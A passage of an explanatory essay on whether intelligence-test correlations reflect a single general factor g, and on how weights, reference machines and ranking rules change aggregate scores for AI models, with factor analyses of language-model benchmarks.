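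### A bottleneck that many tests share

In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published *process overlap theory*, a more specific version of Thomson's idea. They hold that tests draw on verbal and spatial processes, which are useful for particular kinds of test, and on *executive processes*, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction, which are useful for many kinds. In their theory, no single process contributes to every test, so *g* is a result of the correlations, not their cause.

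The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. In his model, strength in any process can make up for weakness in another. Conway and colleagues allow this among spatial processes or among executive ones, but not between the two groups. To solve a spatial puzzle, a person has to meet both the spatial and the executive demands, so we multiply the chances of meeting each. Someone with a 90% chance of meeting the spatial demands and a 50% chance of meeting the executive ones will solve it 45% of the time. Perfect spatial skills would raise that only to 50%, and the same limit would apply to verbal problems with similar executive demands.

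In this theory, weak executive processes limit a person's scores on every kind of test, while the scores of people with strong executive processes depend more on their separate verbal and spatial skills. The theory therefore predicts that tests should correlate more strongly among people of lower ability. Spearman suggested the same pattern in 1927, but the evidence for it is mixed. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, a meta-analysis found the pattern overall, but only a little more than half of its studies directly confirmed it, and the effect doesn't seem to be strong.

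Deary and colleagues tested a related prediction with brain scans of 681 people aged about 73. If the frontal lobes support executive processes, tests should correlate more strongly in people whose frontal lobes have shrunk. The general factor accounted for 53% of the variation in test scores among those with the most shrinkage and 29% among those with the least. But the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to be statistically significant. An older idea, that abilities are less distinct in less able people, also predicts such a difference. Deary and colleagues also doubt that executive processes explain anything, because tests of executive processes look almost identical to tests of *g*. Conway and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say the original theory didn't explain how the executive system works, and that many attention tasks measure individual differences poorly.

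### Thermometers and share indexes

Different explanations of the correlations give test scores different meanings. Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate this with thermometers and economic indexes. If we put several mediocre thermometers in many places, their readings will correlate because the temperature affects them all. Psychometricians call this kind of model *reflective*. A share index is a weighted total of companies' share prices. Those prices tend to rise and fall together, but the index doesn't make any of them go up. Psychometricians call this kind of model *formative*.

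Van der Maas, Kan and Denny Borsboom drew out what this means for intelligence tests in 2014. Their argument has three steps:

1. If a common cause produces the correlations, tests are like thermometers. We can replace one with another, rank them by accuracy, and get a better measurement by adding more of them, without changing what we measure.
2. If mutualism or sampling produces the correlations, there is no common cause to measure. A score is an index, and replacing a test changes what the index is an index of.
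3. No set of tests is then best for every purpose, so people have to choose one on practical grounds. They might want to predict success at school or at work. If a society comes to prize computational thinking, it might add that to its intelligence tests.

They even suggest that the score might include the number of books a person owns, if books help abilities reinforce one another. On this view, Edwin Boring's old proposal that intelligence is whatever the tests test would be right.

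The second step is less damaging to testers than it sounds, because tests can be nearly interchangeable in practice even if no common cause produces their correlations. In the example with two sets of ten tests, the totals would still correlate at 0.85 if each test sampled 36% of Thomson's components, because the calculation used only the correlations between tests. Johnson and colleagues found correlations of nearly 1 between the general factors of different test batteries, but for the same reason these don't establish a common cause. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom acknowledge that indexes made from different tests may correlate highly.

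The models do have different implications when two test batteries rank the same two pupils differently. If there is a common cause, at least one ranking is wrong, and more testing could reveal which. If the scores are indexes, both rankings can be right, just as a stock index of large companies can rise on a day when an index of small ones falls.

### What a common cause would leave undecided

If neuroscientists discovered that *g* is the speed at which nerve cells signal to one another, how well a vocabulary test measures *g* would be a question of fact, however much or little people valued large vocabularies. Researchers could also check past decisions by finding out, for example, whether the questions that Terman and Merrill removed in 1937 to balance the sexes' scores had measured signalling speed better or worse than the ones they kept.

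Even if signalling speed were the common cause of the correlations, school governors would still have to decide whether to select pupils by it. They might care more about knowledge, musical talent or hard work. Values would therefore affect only the choice of what to measure. This is a substantial restriction, because people who agreed to measure the common cause could no longer choose tests simply because they admired the skills involved.

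Facts also limit what people can do with an index. If the governors want to predict exam results, which combination of tests predicts them best is an empirical question. Some parts of the index may also have common causes of their own. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom think working memory may well depend on specific brain processes, even if *g* doesn't. The main difference is that values affect an index at more points, since they help decide what goes into it as well as what it is for.

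Deary and colleagues suggest that *g* could be both an index of many biological features and a common cause of test scores. Stamina, similarly, depends on the heart, lungs and muscles, which may vary separately, and it affects performance in many sports. In their data from older Scots, brain size in early adulthood and a score based on genetic variants linked to education both contributed to *g*, and they also had some effects on narrower abilities. This shows that finding many separate biological influences wouldn't refute a common cause. It doesn't prove that *g* is a real capacity, because the researchers' model included *g* from the start.

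### Evidence beyond the correlations

To separate the four explanations, researchers have to look at what happens when something changes. Suppose that lessons really do improve a child's vocabulary:

| Explanation | What should happen to other abilities |
|---|---|
| Common cause | Nothing, unless the lessons also changed the cause |
| Sampling | Immediate improvement on tests that use the same components |
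| Mutualism | Gradual improvement, as a larger vocabulary helps other abilities to grow |
| Process overlap | Little, unless the lessons improved executive processes |

Training one ability usually does little for unrelated ones, and van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that transfer is often weak and limited to related skills. This fits most easily with a common cause or with process overlap. But mutualism needs only weak effects, as the example with ten abilities illustrates, and a short training study could easily miss them.

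Researchers have also followed people as they grow up. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 24 who took tests of vocabulary and pattern reasoning, 566 of whom were tested again about a year and a half later. People who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. These effects were small, accounting for about 4% and 2% of the differences in improvement. Even so, a model with mutualism fitted far better than one with a common cause or one in which only reasoning helped vocabulary. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports a similar result for 227 children aged six to eight.

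*Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate in latent change score models* (Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues, 2023) argues that the 2017 result may be a statistical illusion. In its example, a professional darts player usually scores 26 and a beginner usually scores 16, but in one round both score 15. The professional will probably improve more in the next round, although neither has learned anything. Similarly, if two teenagers get the same reasoning score but one has a much larger vocabulary, the one with the larger vocabulary may usually reason better and have had a bad day, so a higher score next time wouldn't show that vocabulary had helped.

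The 2017 analysis compared people with the same starting score, so it was open to this error. Sorjonen and colleagues ran the analysis backwards in time. Real effects should have changed from positive to negative, but these stayed weakly positive. They almost disappeared when the researchers stopped holding the starting score constant. These results are a serious problem for the best-known evidence for mutualism, but they aren't evidence that abilities don't help one another. There is also a case for taking the starting score into account, because in the mutualism model growth slows as an ability nears its limit.

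The argument has continued in 2026. Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and reported that reasoning and the ability to learn associations reinforce each other. In August, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models to them (*Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, 2026). One model gave a positive effect, two gave paradoxical results, and one gave no effect. The fifth included no direct influence between the two abilities and still fitted very well. *Executive Function and Language Expression in Preschool Children* (2026) found that when children's language was better than usual for them, their executive skills were relatively better at the next test, but not the reverse. If this holds up, it would be some evidence against process overlap theory, in which executive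 processes constrain the growth of more specific abilities. But the study used the same kind of model as Ren and colleagues, so it may have the same weakness.

Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, examined whether abilities that correlate across children also change together within a child. In one of their four studies, they tested children three times at yearly intervals, starting at ages six to eleven. The pattern of correlations was very stable, but the children who improved across the board in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another study, children aged five to seven had 30 sessions of attention training, and their abilities were much less closely linked within each child over time than between children. Overall, *g* was only very weakly related to the processes by which children developed.

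If growth in a single capacity drove each child's development, we would expect that child's abilities to improve more or less together. But measurements of change are often unreliable, which would weaken any observed correlation between the improvements. A defender of *g* could also reply that the causes of differences between children need not be the causes of each child's development. Differences in adult height are largely genetic, for example, but we can't use them to predict when a particular boy will have his growth spurt.

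Genetic evidence is also mixed. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* (2024) reports that a single genetic factor was a rather poor fit for 12 cognitive measures from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and that three correlated factors fitted much better. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* (2025) used a single factor for six measures, with loadings of 0.99 for intelligence, 0.88 for executive function and 0.78 for processing speed. The factor's resemblance to intelligence isn't surprising, since intelligence was one of the six measures.

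Even a strong genetic factor is compatible with mutualism. In the example with two abilities, a gene that raised the limit for vocabulary by 10 points would raise adult vocabulary by 10.4 points and reasoning by 2.1, so geneticists would find that it affected both. A more informative test is whether genetic influences follow the tests' loadings on *g*, as they should if they act through a common cause. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) examined the genetic links between seven cognitive tests and 20 other traits, such as brain volume and loneliness. Fifteen of the traits were significantly associated with genetic *g*. Five, including educational attainment and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, showed signs of more specific links. A common cause could explain much of the genetic overlap, but probably not all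 of it.

Nobody has found a feature of the brain that accounts for most of *g*. Deary and colleagues report that the general health of the brain's connecting fibres accounts for about 10% of the variation in *g*, and that several brain measures combined account for about 20% in older people. They expect better tools to raise this figure. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom would expect a search for a brain area or gene "for" *g* to fail, just as a search for where in the body health is located would fail. The 20% figure is consistent with both views. Deary and colleagues lean towards a real *g*, but they say that researchers can't yet choose between Spearman and Thomson on either statistical or biological grounds.

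More than one of these explanations can be true. Kievit and colleagues think it most likely that children differ in some general way from an early age and that mutualism then amplifies the differences. Van der Maas and colleagues have built a model that combines mutualism, sampling and a few especially influential processes such as working memory. The governors might then find that a single capacity accounts for only part of what their tests share.

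### Is *g* a natural kind?

Philosophers call a category a *natural kind* if it marks a division that exists in nature, regardless of which classifications people find useful. Gold is a standard example, because all gold atoms have 79 protons and this explains how gold behaves. If *g* were a natural kind, psychologists could hope to discover what intelligence is, as chemists discovered what gold is.

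Serpico, in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, argues that the usual view of *g* relies on a hidden belief in an inborn essence. A heritability of 80% means only that genetic differences account for 80% of the variation in a particular population and environment, not that 80% of anyone's intelligence comes from their genes. Yet many researchers conclude from the high heritability of IQ that genes largely determine how intelligent a person is. Serpico also considers a looser definition of a kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Members of a species resemble one another partly because they interbreed, even if no single feature is essential, and mutualism might keep mental abilities together in a similar way. He concludes that we don't need to treat intelligence as a kind at all.

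Hood (2008), in *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, argues that *g* makes sense only as a relation between people, not as a cause inside any of them. Hood still thinks psychologists must treat abilities as real when measuring them, and that doing so is harmless and productive.

Something can be real without being a natural kind or a single cause. A person's height is an index, the sum of the lengths of their legs, trunk, neck and head, but it still affects whether they can walk through a low doorway without ducking. We don't have to decide how much the legs should count, because the parts are stacked and only their total length matters for fitting through the doorway. If *g* is also an index, nobody has yet found anything in nature that determines how much vocabulary should count relative to puzzles.

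## When the choice of tests and weights changes the ranking

If nothing in nature determines how much vocabulary should count relative to puzzles, people who value them differently will build different composite scores, but those scores may still produce the same ranking. Suppose Ann and Ben each want to rank several hundred pupils or AI models. They disagree so completely about which skills matter that Ann averages five tests and Ben averages five others. How closely their rankings match depends on how strongly the ten tests correlate.

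We can work this out for any number of tests. Suppose Ann and Ben use *k* tests each, and every pair of tests correlates at *r*. As with Spearman's model, we scale each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We use totals instead of averages, which doesn't change the correlation.

1. Multiply Ann's total by Ben's. This gives *k*² products, each of one of her tests and one of his. Across many test-takers each product averages *r*, so together they average *k*²*r*.
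2. Multiply Ann's total by itself. This gives *k* products of a test with itself, which average 1, and *k*(*k* − 1) products of two different tests, which average *r*. Together they average *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*. Ben's total gives the same figure.
3. Divide the result of step 1 by the result of step 2, and cancel a *k*:

correlation between the composites = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With five tests each, the results are:

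| Correlation between any two tests | Correlation between the composites | Pairs of test-takers that Ann and Ben put in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0.43 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 43% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Two unrelated rankings would disagree about 50% of pairs.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects test results for AI models, found a median correlation of 0.73 among AI benchmarks. At that level, Ann and Ben could disagree about which skills matter and still rank about seven in eight pairs the same way. At 0.05, they would agree only slightly more often than chance. Adding tests would increase their agreement, but slowly. With 20 tests each, their composites would correlate at 0.94 if the tests correlated at 0.43, but at only 0.51 if the tests correlated at 0.05.

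This calculation overstates how closely Ann's and Ben's rankings would agree, because it assumes that her tests correlate with his as strongly as they do with each other. People with different values tend to choose different kinds of test. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If Ann chose five coding tests and Ben chose five mathematics tests, their composites would correlate at roughly 0.82 instead of 0.93. However many tests of these kinds they added, the correlation could not rise above 0.68 ÷ 0.79, or 0.86.

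### Same tests, different weights

People may also agree on a list of tests but disagree about how much each should count. The 1938 theorem that Johnson and colleagues cited shows that such disagreement often matters little when there are many positively correlated tests and people spread positive weights across them. The American statistician Samuel Wilks proved it in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. The statistician Howard Wainer later cited it to help explain why almost any formula for combining information seems to outperform people's own judgement.

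It is easiest to see why this works when every pair of tests correlates at the same *r*. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average product of the two composites is

*r* + (1 − *r*) × (sum over all tests of Ann's weight × Ben's weight)

We get the average square of Ann's composite by replacing Ben's weights with hers. When people spread their weights over many tests, each weight is small, and the sum of the products is close to zero. Both expressions are then close to *r*, so their ratio is nearly 1.

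Some examples show that the theorem's conditions matter. In the rows marked "3 to 1", Ann gives one half of the tests three times as much weight as the other half, and Ben does the reverse.

| Number of tests | Correlation between tests | Weights | Correlation between the composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 3 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.43 | 3 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0 | 3 to 1 | 0.60 |
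| 10 | 0.43 | Ann puts 90% on one test, Ben 90% on another | 0.50 |

Adding more tests doesn't bring Ann's and Ben's rankings closer together if the tests are unrelated, or if Ann and Ben each give almost all the weight to one favourite test.

The weights also have to be positive. Suppose one official adds a model's virology score to its mathematics score, while another subtracts it because she worries about biological weapons. If the two tests have the same spread, the officials' totals are uncorrelated, however strongly the test scores correlate. The second total might be a sensible way to decide which models to release, but nobody would call it a measure of intelligence.

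### Close competitors

A high correlation describes a whole population, but people often want to know which of two leading systems is better. Suppose one system scores 80 for coding and 60 for writing, and another scores 62 for coding and 78 for writing. With equal weights, both average 70. If coding counts for 60%, the first system wins 72 to 68.4. If writing counts for 60%, the second wins 71.6 to 68.

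This can happen even when the two tests correlate strongly. If we add five weaker systems that score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on both tests, coding and writing correlate at 0.91 across the seven. Everyone will agree on the order of the five weaker systems and rank them below the other two, but the correlation doesn't help decide which of those two should rank first.

We can calculate how far people's values would have to differ to change the ranking. If the second system scored 66 for writing instead of 78, it would trail by 18 points in coding and lead by 6 in writing. The first system would then rank higher whenever coding counted for more than 6 ÷ (18 + 6), or 25%, of the total. Someone who gave coding 40% and someone who gave it 60% would therefore choose the same system. If one system is better at everything, it ranks first under any set of positive weights.

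### A ranking is not a pass mark

People who agree about the ranking may still disagree about whether any system on it is generally intelligent. Suppose examiners made both tests harder, and every system lost 30 points. The correlations and the ranking would stay the same, but systems that used to pass might now fail. The AGI scores from Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 above GPT-4, which few people would dispute, but they don't show how high a score AGI requires. DeepMind's "Competent" and "Expert" levels are two possible standards, and a system could meet the first without meeting the second.

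People also have to decide whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose a third system scores 66 for both coding and writing, and the pass mark is 65. With equal weights, it ranks last because its average is 66 and the other two systems average 70. All three pass if the pass mark applies to the average, but only the third passes if it applies to each test. GPT-5's zero for memory storage raises the same issue. In an average, the zero lowers the model's total by at most 10 points out of 100, but if every ability is essential, the zero alone disqualifies the model.

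### Including every possible test

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing tests by including all of them. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the problems in an ordinary intelligence test, and the weights on them, depend partly on the testers' culture and values. They wanted to replace these choices with mathematics. Their formula is

universal intelligence = sum over all computable environments of 2⁻ᴷ × *V*

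An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. It is computable if a computer program could simulate it. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, on a scale where the maximum is 1. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

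They needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. The no free lunch theorem, which both sides cited in the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis, gives another reason. Suppose a forecaster sees two days of weather, each wet or dry, and has to predict the third. There are eight possible three-day sequences. Predicting "the same as yesterday" is right for four of them, and so is predicting "the opposite of yesterday". If all eight count equally, no method can beat any other. But if the all-wet and all-dry sequences each count three times as much as any other, "the same as yesterday" scores 67% and "the opposite of yesterday" scores 33%.

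Unless some problems count more than others, "good at problems in general" can't distinguish a good learner from a bad one. Some critics conclude from this result, the no-free-lunch theorem, that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. This is a good reply, but it means their measure depends on the weights they choose.

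Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone taking an intelligence test might be asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits all four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should expect simple patterns, so a test should, on average, reward it for doing so.

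The weights affect which agents count as intelligent. Deep Blue played chess superbly, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing else. According to Legg and Hutter, it would score lower than a very basic program that records the results of its actions and usually repeats the one that has worked best. That suits their aim of measuring breadth, but someone who cares about solving hard problems might prefer weights that favoured Deep Blue. They also say it is hard to know how well people would score, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses.

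### The reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Chess needs many instructions in most programming languages, but only one in a language with a built-in command for chess. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs whose lengths they measure. Changing the machine changes the measured length of an environment's program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

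Suppose a maze has a 10-bit program and a card game has a 13-bit program on one machine, so the maze counts for eight times as much. On another machine, the lengths are swapped. An agent that scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game ranks above an agent with the opposite scores on the first machine and below it on the second. The ranking reverses as it did in the coding and writing example, but here the cause is the choice of machine rather than a choice about which skill matters more.

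Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's score. AIXI is an idealised agent that gets the highest possible universal intelligence when it uses the same reference machine as the test. If AIXI's first action is to go left, we can invent an environment in which going left first means no reward ever, while any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. We can then choose a reference machine for the test that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.999, even if it does everything else badly.

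They also proved that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the machine to suit it. That machine gives most of the weight to an environment that stops all rewards as soon as an agent behaves differently from the favoured one. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had admitted that changing the machine can change the order of agents, but they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor if both machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their own examples are unnatural choices, but it is difficult to say what makes a machine natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by how easily they could imitate one another, but proved that this method has no stable answer. We could instead require a short translation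 between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then we would have to choose the standard. This requirement may not exclude rigged machines either, because a machine that gives ordinary environments only a thousandth as much weight as the rigged environment may need just ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

These results show that mathematics alone doesn't determine the weights, but not that two sensible machines would rank real AI systems very differently. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's measure as one of a family of measures, which allows any non-negative weights that give every agent a definite score.

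Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, compares systems without using weights. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more besides. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, because whenever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. Bennett's tasks depend on a system's body and surroundings, so this proof may not apply to them. But his rule still doesn't rank the systems people argue about, which can each do something the other can't.

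### Combining rankings instead of scores

Adding scores requires a set of weights and assumes that a point in coding is worth the same as a point in writing. This is why the pluralists that Oldenburg and colleagues describe would report separate results for each field.

People who accept adding scores can still influence the result by accident. Suppose the writing test in the earlier example has two possible answers per question, and the examiners replace half of the answer key with random answers. Each system then gets half of its old score plus 25 points from chance matches, so the scores of 60 and 78 become 55 and 64. The second system still leads on writing, but by 9 points instead of 18, so the first system now wins overall by 67.5 to 63. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because a test with a wide spread of scores influences the average more than a test with a narrow one.

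One way to avoid the problem is to ignore the scores and use only each task's ranking, as if the tasks were voters and the models were candidates. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every such voting system has a flaw. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied his theorem to AI. With at least three models and three tasks, no method that uses only rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

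- No single task always decides the final order.
- If one model beats another on every task, it finishes above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each task, not on which other models take part.
- The method works for every possible set of results.

Many AI benchmarks rank models by *win rate*, the share of contests against other models that each one wins. An example from Zhang and Hardt shows that this breaks the third condition. Models P, Q and R compete on nine tasks. The order is P, Q, R on four tasks; Q, R, P on three; and R, P, Q on two. Then model S joins and always finishes immediately behind Q.

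| Model | Wins before S joins (out of 18) | Wins after S joins (out of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 16 |
| Q | 10 | 19 |
| R | 7 | 9 |
| S | – | 10 |

P and Q were tied, but adding S to the comparison puts Q clearly ahead, although neither P nor Q has changed. Q gains because it beats S on every task, while P beats S on only six. A company could exploit this by releasing a slightly worse version of its own best model.

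*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cases in real results for older language models. It ranks 15 models on a world history test by their average position for accuracy, speed and length of output. After the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind two models it had previously beaten. Reversals like this occurred in 44 of 57 subjects.

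We could avoid this by comparing models two at a time and preferring the one that wins on more criteria, but then there may be no ranking. On a test of formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. So each model lost to one of the others. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

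Their main argument is more optimistic. Arrow's fourth condition requires a method to handle every possible set of results, but real results have patterns. For example, when models are lined up from smallest to largest, each criterion may have one model that does best, with the others doing worse the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of criteria, a majority vote then always gives a consistent ranking. Across almost 200,000 combinations of models, criteria and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random results. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Most of these comparisons involved only three to five models, and larger sets of models tend to have fewer of these patterns.

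### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Combining results is therefore easiest when the tasks or criteria measure much the same thing, which is also when there is least reason to use more than one. Zhang and Hardt measured this trade-off in 18 benchmarks. They defined *diversity* as the extent to which tasks rank models differently, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones. They defined *sensitivity* as how far the final ranking can move after a change that should be irrelevant. To measure it, they replaced some correct answers with random ones in the seven benchmarks that average scores, and added weaker models to the 11 that use win rates.

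The more diverse benchmarks were generally more sensitive. OpenLLM, a collection of six tasks covering common sense, mathematics and science, had a diversity of 0.82, and a model could move by up to 86% of the length of the ranking. For SuperGLUE, whose language tasks are more alike, the figures were 0.13 and 33%. GLUE was an exception, with a diversity of only 0.16 but a maximum movement of 72%. These movements are extreme cases, found by an algorithm that searched for the most disruptive changes and could randomise up to about 99% of the answers to a task.

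Randomising 99% of a task's answers shrinks every gap between models on that task to a hundredth of its size, so it has the same effect on the average as cutting the task's weight to a hundredth. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured how much the ranking in the seven averaged benchmarks depends on the weights. Their result agrees with the calculation for Ann and Ben: when tasks correlate weakly, people who care about different tasks will get different rankings.

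### Which choices evidence can settle

Researchers can measure how strongly tests correlate, whether one system beats another on every test, and at what weights a different system would rank first. They can also compare methods of combining results. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training to put it in first place. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model needed 22 tasks under win rates, 13 under averages and 12 under majority voting. This is a good reason to use win rates if cheating is the main worry. But adding an irrelevant model can change a model's win rate, while its average stays the same. Researchers can measure how common each problem is, but the people who run the benchmark still have to decide which one they would rather accept.

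Some weights are partly factual too. A forecaster can check how often wet days follow wet days, and anyone who uses the formula from Dhar and colleagues can count how often each task comes up. Suppose that out of every 100 requests hospital staff make to an AI model, 90 are for drafting a letter and 10 are for checking whether two drugs are safe together. One model gets 95% of letters and 80% of drug checks right, and another gets 90% of both right. Weighted by the number of requests, the first model scores 93.5% and the second scores 90%. But the first gets 4.5 letters and two drug checks wrong, while the second gets nine letters and one drug check wrong.

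The hospital should therefore choose the second model if a mistake about drugs is more than 4.5 times as bad as a mistake in a letter. Doctors can estimate how many patients each kind of mistake would harm, and how badly. They can't discover by experiment how many confusing letters are as bad as one poisoning, so the decision depends on a value judgement, but almost everyone would put the number well above 4.5.

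People can disagree seriously about how much a model's skill at writing poetry should count relative to its skill at proving theorems. One response is to publish each test's results separately and let users combine them. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight methods of combining results and can rank systems according to users' preferences. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses benchmarks that let users request weights from a permitted set. A poet and a mathematician could then each find the best model for their purposes without first agreeing on what intelligence is, though neither could give weight to a skill that nobody has tested.

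## Whether the abilities of AI systems vary together

If scores on AI benchmarks correlate strongly, people who value different skills will still rank most models in the same order. The correlations might also be evidence of a common cause inside the models, as Spearman thought correlations between people's test scores were evidence of one in people. Researchers have therefore begun to analyse benchmarks the way psychologists analyse mental tests, with models in place of people. They mostly find positive correlations, often stronger than those in people, but they disagree about how many factors the correlations reflect.

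### Three factors or one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks from the HELM benchmark. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and predicting text, accounted for 82% of the variation. These factors correlated with one another at only 0.22 to 0.51, so the researchers concluded that the models had several distinct abilities.

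With only 29 models, a couple of unusual ones can greatly affect a factor. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, while none of the other 27 models scored above 1.04, so the factor mostly separates those two from the rest. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model fit the data poorly, though a second method gave much the same three factors.

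Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample, starting with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removing near-copies, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, and expected to find those four abilities with a general factor above them. A statistical model with that structure gave impossible results, including negative leftover variation. A model with one general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading worked better. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human tests.

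Part of the difference from people may come from the tests. Half had about 300 questions or more, and a model doesn't get tired, so chance affected its scores less. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. All 12 tests used text, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac also removed some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test. They called the result "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or only achievement.

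The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. A common rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variation than an average test does. A stricter one, *parallel analysis*, generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps only the factors that are larger than random scores usually produce. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight skills, but Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?* that it used the looser rule, with 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used parallel analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. But in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), up to three factors passed parallel analysis, and the largest accounted for almost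 70% of the variation.

The ADeLe Team, who have developed a rival way of evaluating AI, object that models can't have only one to three underlying abilities if they are also "jagged", meaning surprisingly good at some things and bad at others. But both can be true, because these underlying abilities, or factors, describe how models differ from one another. If every model wrote well and remembered badly, each would be jagged, but a single factor might still describe all the differences between them.

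Their stronger objection is that an ability every model has, or every model lacks, can't appear as a factor. If all the models in a sample scored zero for memory storage, as GPT-5 did, a factor analysis wouldn't show that it was missing. The ADeLe Team instead define 18 abilities in advance and rate how much of each one a task requires. This avoids the problem, though someone has to choose which abilities to include.

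### Claudiness

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for what a single general dimension misses. He used *principal component analysis*, in which the first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

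The first component captured about half the variation, and its main weights were all positive and fairly similar. The second was borderline under parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, does office work or plays a factory-building game, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham first described the pattern in similar terms, but named it "Claudiness" after a colleague recognised it as characteristic of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

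He thinks Anthropic made Claude this way on purpose, by concentrating on coding and other multi-step work. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the profile may not describe Claude today. But it is an example of a company's priorities affecting the correlations.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) also finds a small second dimension, which separates benchmarks by subject. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes a method for putting models on one capability scale, acknowledges that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. The method's single score still predicts most benchmark results well.

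The size of the first component also depends on the range of tests. Burnham's tests included video and games as well as mathematics and coding, which may be one reason his first component was smaller than most. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that one component captured 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on cybersecurity tasks, but results from a single field are weak evidence about general ability.

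### Has the general factor weakened?

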